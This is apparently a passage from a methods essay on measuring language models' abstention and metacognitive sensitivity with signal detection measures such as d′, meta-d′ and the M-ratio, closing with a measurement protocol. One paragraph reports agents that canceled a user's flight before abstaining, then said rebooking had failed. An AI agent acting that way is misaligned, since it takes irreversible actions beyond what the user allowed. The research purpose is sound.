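Giving two models the same questions also helps, because much of the variation between questions cancels out. Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If the analysis ignores that both models answered the same problems, two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 percentage points for the result to be significant. Pairing the results by problem and averaging over repeated answers reduces this to 2 to 4 points.

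### Pooling unlike questions

Suppose half the incomplete questions have an obvious gap, which adds 3 units of evidence, and half have a subtle one, which adds 1. The average is 2, but the mixture of the two bell curves is wider than either curve. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) works through an example with these numbers. Both original curves had a standard deviation of 1, but a single curve fitted to the mixture had a mean of 1.88 and a standard deviation of 1.32.

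Computing d′ from a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates makes the problem worse, because the result then depends on the threshold. For this mixture, d′ is 1.4 with the threshold at 0, 2.0 with the threshold at 2, and 2.4 with the threshold at 3. Two models with identical evidence but different thresholds would seem to differ in sensitivity.

Pooling different thresholds also distorts d′. Trippas and colleagues combined the response rates of two people who both had a d′ of 1 but thresholds of 0 and 1.5, and got a d′ of 0.76. The rates averaged over datasets in the commit–abstain study have the same flaw. More data does not correct such errors. Rouder and Lu, in *An introduction to Bayesian hierarchical models*, showed that ignoring differences between people and items in memory experiments makes estimates of sensitivity too low, however large the sample.

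The M-ratio tends to err in the other direction. *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* (Rahnev and Fleming, 2019) describes a hypothetical test in which half the stimuli are invisible and half are obvious. Participants would be right 75% of the time and could easily give low confidence for the invisible stimuli and high confidence for the obvious ones. In real data from 31 people, analyzing all contrast levels together instead of only the most common one raised meta-d′ by 0.24 and the M-ratio by 0.18 but did not significantly change d′.

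The simplest solution is to analyze each kind of gap separately. Another is to fit a hierarchical model that allows for differences between items as well as people. Trippas and colleagues fitted one to 22 reasoning studies with 993 participants and found no systematic difference in width between the two curves, whereas earlier analyses of pooled data had found one. *Estimating trial-level effects*, a guide to the R package hmetad, covers meta-d′ models with effects for both participants and items. But one model with greedy decoding gives only one response per question, so separating the questions' effects would require several models or prompts.

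### Resampling by template

Questions made from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so treating them as independent makes confidence intervals too narrow. The 1,200 logic problems that Villuri and colleagues used came from 30 logical structures, with 40 problems each. If results within a structure had a correlation of 0.1, the 1,200 problems would give about as much information as 245 independent ones, by the standard formula for clustered samples.

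Villuri and colleagues therefore calculated their intervals by drawing 30 structures at random with replacement, recomputing the result, and repeating this 2,000 times. For missing evidence, the same method would draw whole templates and keep both versions of each question together. Murayama, Sakaki and colleagues found a related problem in human studies of metacognition. The usual analysis computes one score per participant and then compares the scores. When items differ, this produces far too many false positives, whichever measure of accuracy researchers use.

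### Getting more than one point on the curve

A plain abstention rate on each kind of question gives one point on the type-1 ROC, and calculating d′ from it requires assuming that the evidence distributions for the two kinds of question are equally wide. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* reports that, across 11 datasets on human visual detection, d′ was on average 29% to 36% higher than dₐ, a measure of sensitivity that allows for unequal widths. The error was larger for people with stricter criteria. If gaps widen a model's evidence distribution in the same way, d′ will overstate the sensitivity of models that rarely abstain.

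If the logits are available, a researcher can trace the whole curve from one run by applying different thresholds to the logit margin. This assumes that the margin before the first token reflects the eventual response, which is less likely when the model reasons before answering. The curve shows what other thresholds would achieve, but not whether an instruction could get the model to adopt them.

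Changing the instructions or the stated penalty for a wrong answer tests the model's actual behavior and doesn't require logits, but the method only works if sensitivity stays the same. Villuri and colleagues checked this assumption with 90 combinations of model, wording, answer labels and option order. For each model, accuracy varied two to eight times as much as the margin's AUROC, so the prompts mostly moved the threshold. Prompts don't always do this, as GPT-5's results on the deleted "the" task showed. The small models that Moon tested also barely responded to stated scoring rules.

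A threshold also has to be refitted for each prompt. When Villuri and colleagues applied a threshold fitted on one wording to another, accuracy was 77% to 83% if the average margins were similar, but 63% to 75% if they differed by about two standard deviations.

Changing the temperature is a poor substitute for changing the threshold, because it also changes the answers. Cacioli raised the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 and found that the criterion moved as expected, but the AUROC also rose by 0.07 to 0.15. Over the same range, the base version of Llama-3-8B fell from 59.2% to 33.6% accuracy on one set of questions. Errors in marking the answers make the exact figures uncertain.

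### Confidence ratings that cluster

Models' ratings cluster on a few round numbers, which leaves few distinct values to fit. The six main models that Dai and Wang tested used 15 to 28 of the 101 values on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ratings had an entropy of 0.95 to 1.88 bits, compared with 6.66 bits if they had used every value equally often.

Clustered confidence ratings lower AUROC2 even when confidence is otherwise ideal. An ideal observer with a d′ of 2 has an AUROC2 of 0.80 when it rates confidence on a continuous scale. If it gave the top rating on 68% of trials, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did, and a single lower rating on the rest, its AUROC2 would be 0.72.

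Meta-d′ would still be 2, but with two ratings the fit uses three parameters to match four proportions, so the data would provide little test of its assumptions. If one of the ratings is also rare among wrong answers, a few trials largely determine the result.

Clustering also complicates the finding that a scale from 0 to 20 works best. Dai and Wang give the formula for meta-d′ as z(type-2 hit rate) − z(type-2 false-alarm rate) at one cut-off. This is the older type-2 d′, which changes with the position of the cut-off. They rescaled all ratings from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.9 or, in a second version, 0.95 as high. At 0.9, only the top rating counts as high on a scale from 0 to 10, but the top two count on a scale from 0 to 20. Part of the 0-to-20 scale's apparent advantage may therefore come from where the cut-off falls.

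Narrowing the scale doesn't spread the ratings out. When Dai and Wang used a scale from 60 to 100, the middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's ratings covered only 3.1% of that range. Where the interface provides them, the probabilities the model assigns to each possible rating, or to "sufficient" and "insufficient", are a better source of graded confidence.

Estimates can also depend on how a continuous measure is grouped into levels. Cacioli divided log-probabilities into 20 bins of equal width, and at the lowest temperature most of Mistral's bins were sparse. The estimate of dₐ was 1.86, with an interval from 1.51 to 4.55. The criterion was −2.88 with an interval of zero width, probably because the estimate had reached a limit rather than because it was precise. With equal numbers of answers in each bin, Mistral's dₐ was between 1.45 and 1.59 across temperatures.

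### Rates of 0 or 1

When a rate of 0 or 1 leaves d′ undefined, researchers often apply the log-linear correction, which Hautus described in 1995. It adds half a response to each count and one trial to each total:

corrected rate = (count + 0.5) / (trials + 1)

The corrected d′ is finite, but its value can depend largely on the number of test questions. If a model abstains on 40% of insufficient questions and never on sufficient ones, the corrected d′ is 2.3 with 100 questions of each kind and 3.0 with 1,000. With 100, the data are also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 3%, which would make d′ about 1.6.

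If a model never abstains, its corrected d′ depends only on the number of questions of each type. With equal numbers of sufficient and insufficient questions, it is exactly 0, which could be mistaken for evidence that the model has no sensitivity. With 100 insufficient and 1,000 sufficient questions, it is 0.7, although the model still never abstains. In these cases, it is better to report the counts and use the logit margin instead of d′.

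### Unstable ratios

An M-ratio can be far off when d′ is small. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, looked at a large collection of human data, including only people with at least 400 trials and a d′ above 0.5. Even so, 2.4% had a negative M-ratio and 4% had one above 1.5. In studies with fewer than 200 trials per person, these figures were 4% and 10%.

In simulations by Guggenmos, two M-ratios from the same observer had a correlation of only 0.2 when accuracy was 60% and each session had 250 trials. With 400 to 600 trials, the correlation was about 0.4 at 60% accuracy and 0.8 at 80%. Guggenmos therefore recommends aiming for about 80% accuracy. Limiting the M-ratio to a plausible range, or estimating it hierarchically, made it more reliable in the simulations, mainly when trials were few or accuracy was low.

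The ratio of output d′ to probe d′ has a larger denominator but still takes many questions to estimate precisely. For model E, with a probe d′ of 2 and an output d′ of 1, the 95% interval for the ratio would be roughly 0.3 to 0.7 with 100 questions of each kind, and about 0.4 to 0.6 with 400 of each. These intervals assume that the questions are independent and that the errors in the two d′ values are unrelated. Resampling the questions and recomputing both values each time avoids the second assumption.

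### The probe's head start

A researcher can offset the probe's advantage from training on labeled examples by using the same examples to fit a threshold for the logit margin, or to train a small classifier on several output scores. If the threshold or classifier then performs as well as the probe, the output already contained the information.

The text-only control matters here too. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, ten visible features of the 4B model's answers, such as length and format, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for the probe.

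### Hedged and partial abstentions

An answer such as "$26, assuming a 25% discount" has to count as something, and the choice can change the result. Suppose that a model responds as follows to 100 questions of each kind:

| Question | Abstains | States an assumption and answers | Answers outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Sufficient | 5 | 10 | 85 |

If only full abstentions count, d′ is 1.39 and the criterion is 0.95. If hedges (answers with stated assumptions) count too, d′ is 1.56 and the criterion is 0.26. The hedges here behave like weaker abstentions, so including them mostly moves the criterion. If the model had hedged on 30 of the questions with sufficient evidence, including hedges would lower d′ to 0.91. A researcher who keeps the three categories separate can treat them as a rating scale and plot both points.

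Abstention is also harder to measure in agents because they can act before they abstain. Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe agents that canceled a flight, found no suitable replacement, and then told the user that the rebooking had failed. For tasks that change something, the researchers therefore counted an abstention only if the agent had refrained from acting and said so in its final message.

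Some replies fit no category, such as those from Qwen3's 8B model that contained neither YES nor NO. Leaving them out raises the model's accuracy on the logic problems from 84.8% to 93.7%, so a study should report the number of such replies.

### Reasoning between the decision and the report

If a model reasons between its answer and its confidence rating, it may notice a mistake, which can push the M-ratio above 1 even if the original decision left out no information. Asking for the decision and the rating together avoids most of this. In the human data that Guggenmos analyzed, M-ratios were also more reliable when the two were given together, with an average test–retest correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.51 when the rating was given separately.

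The decision may also come before the line reserved for the final answer. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, 56% of the usable answers to 510 logic questions stated the correct conclusion before that line. A probe placed just before the line could be reading that stated conclusion. A fair comparison between a probe and the logit margin should take both from the same token, ideally the last one before the model writes anything.

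### A measurement protocol

These limits suggest the following procedure for comparing what a model detects with what it does:

1. Write at least 400 matched pairs of questions from many templates. In one version, remove a fact that the answer requires, and in the other, remove one that it doesn't. Use one kind of gap and a narrow range of difficulty, or analyze each kind separately.
2. In a free pass, use a prompt that permits abstaining. Record the logit margin before the first token and sort the replies into abstentions, hedged answers, outright answers and unusable replies. Repeat with a stricter and a more lenient instruction to see whether d′ stays the same. If the model samples its words at random, collect several replies to each question.
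3. In a forced pass, make the model answer the complete version of every question. Analyze the pairs it gets wrong separately, since abstaining on those may be reasonable.
4. In a second forced pass, have the model judge each question "sufficient" or "insufficient" and give its confidence in the same reply. Use the probabilities of the possible ratings if they are available. Only this pass gives a meta-d′.
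5. Train a probe on the activations at the end of the free-pass prompt, holding out whole templates and choosing the layer without using the test questions. Fit a threshold for the margin, and train a classifier on the text alone, with the same labels.
6. Report d′ and the criterion for the free replies, the margin, the probe and the forced judgments, along with meta-d′ and both ratios. Calculate intervals by resampling templates, and show the raw counts. If the d′ of the forced judgments is below about 1, report meta-d′ and d′ without dividing them.
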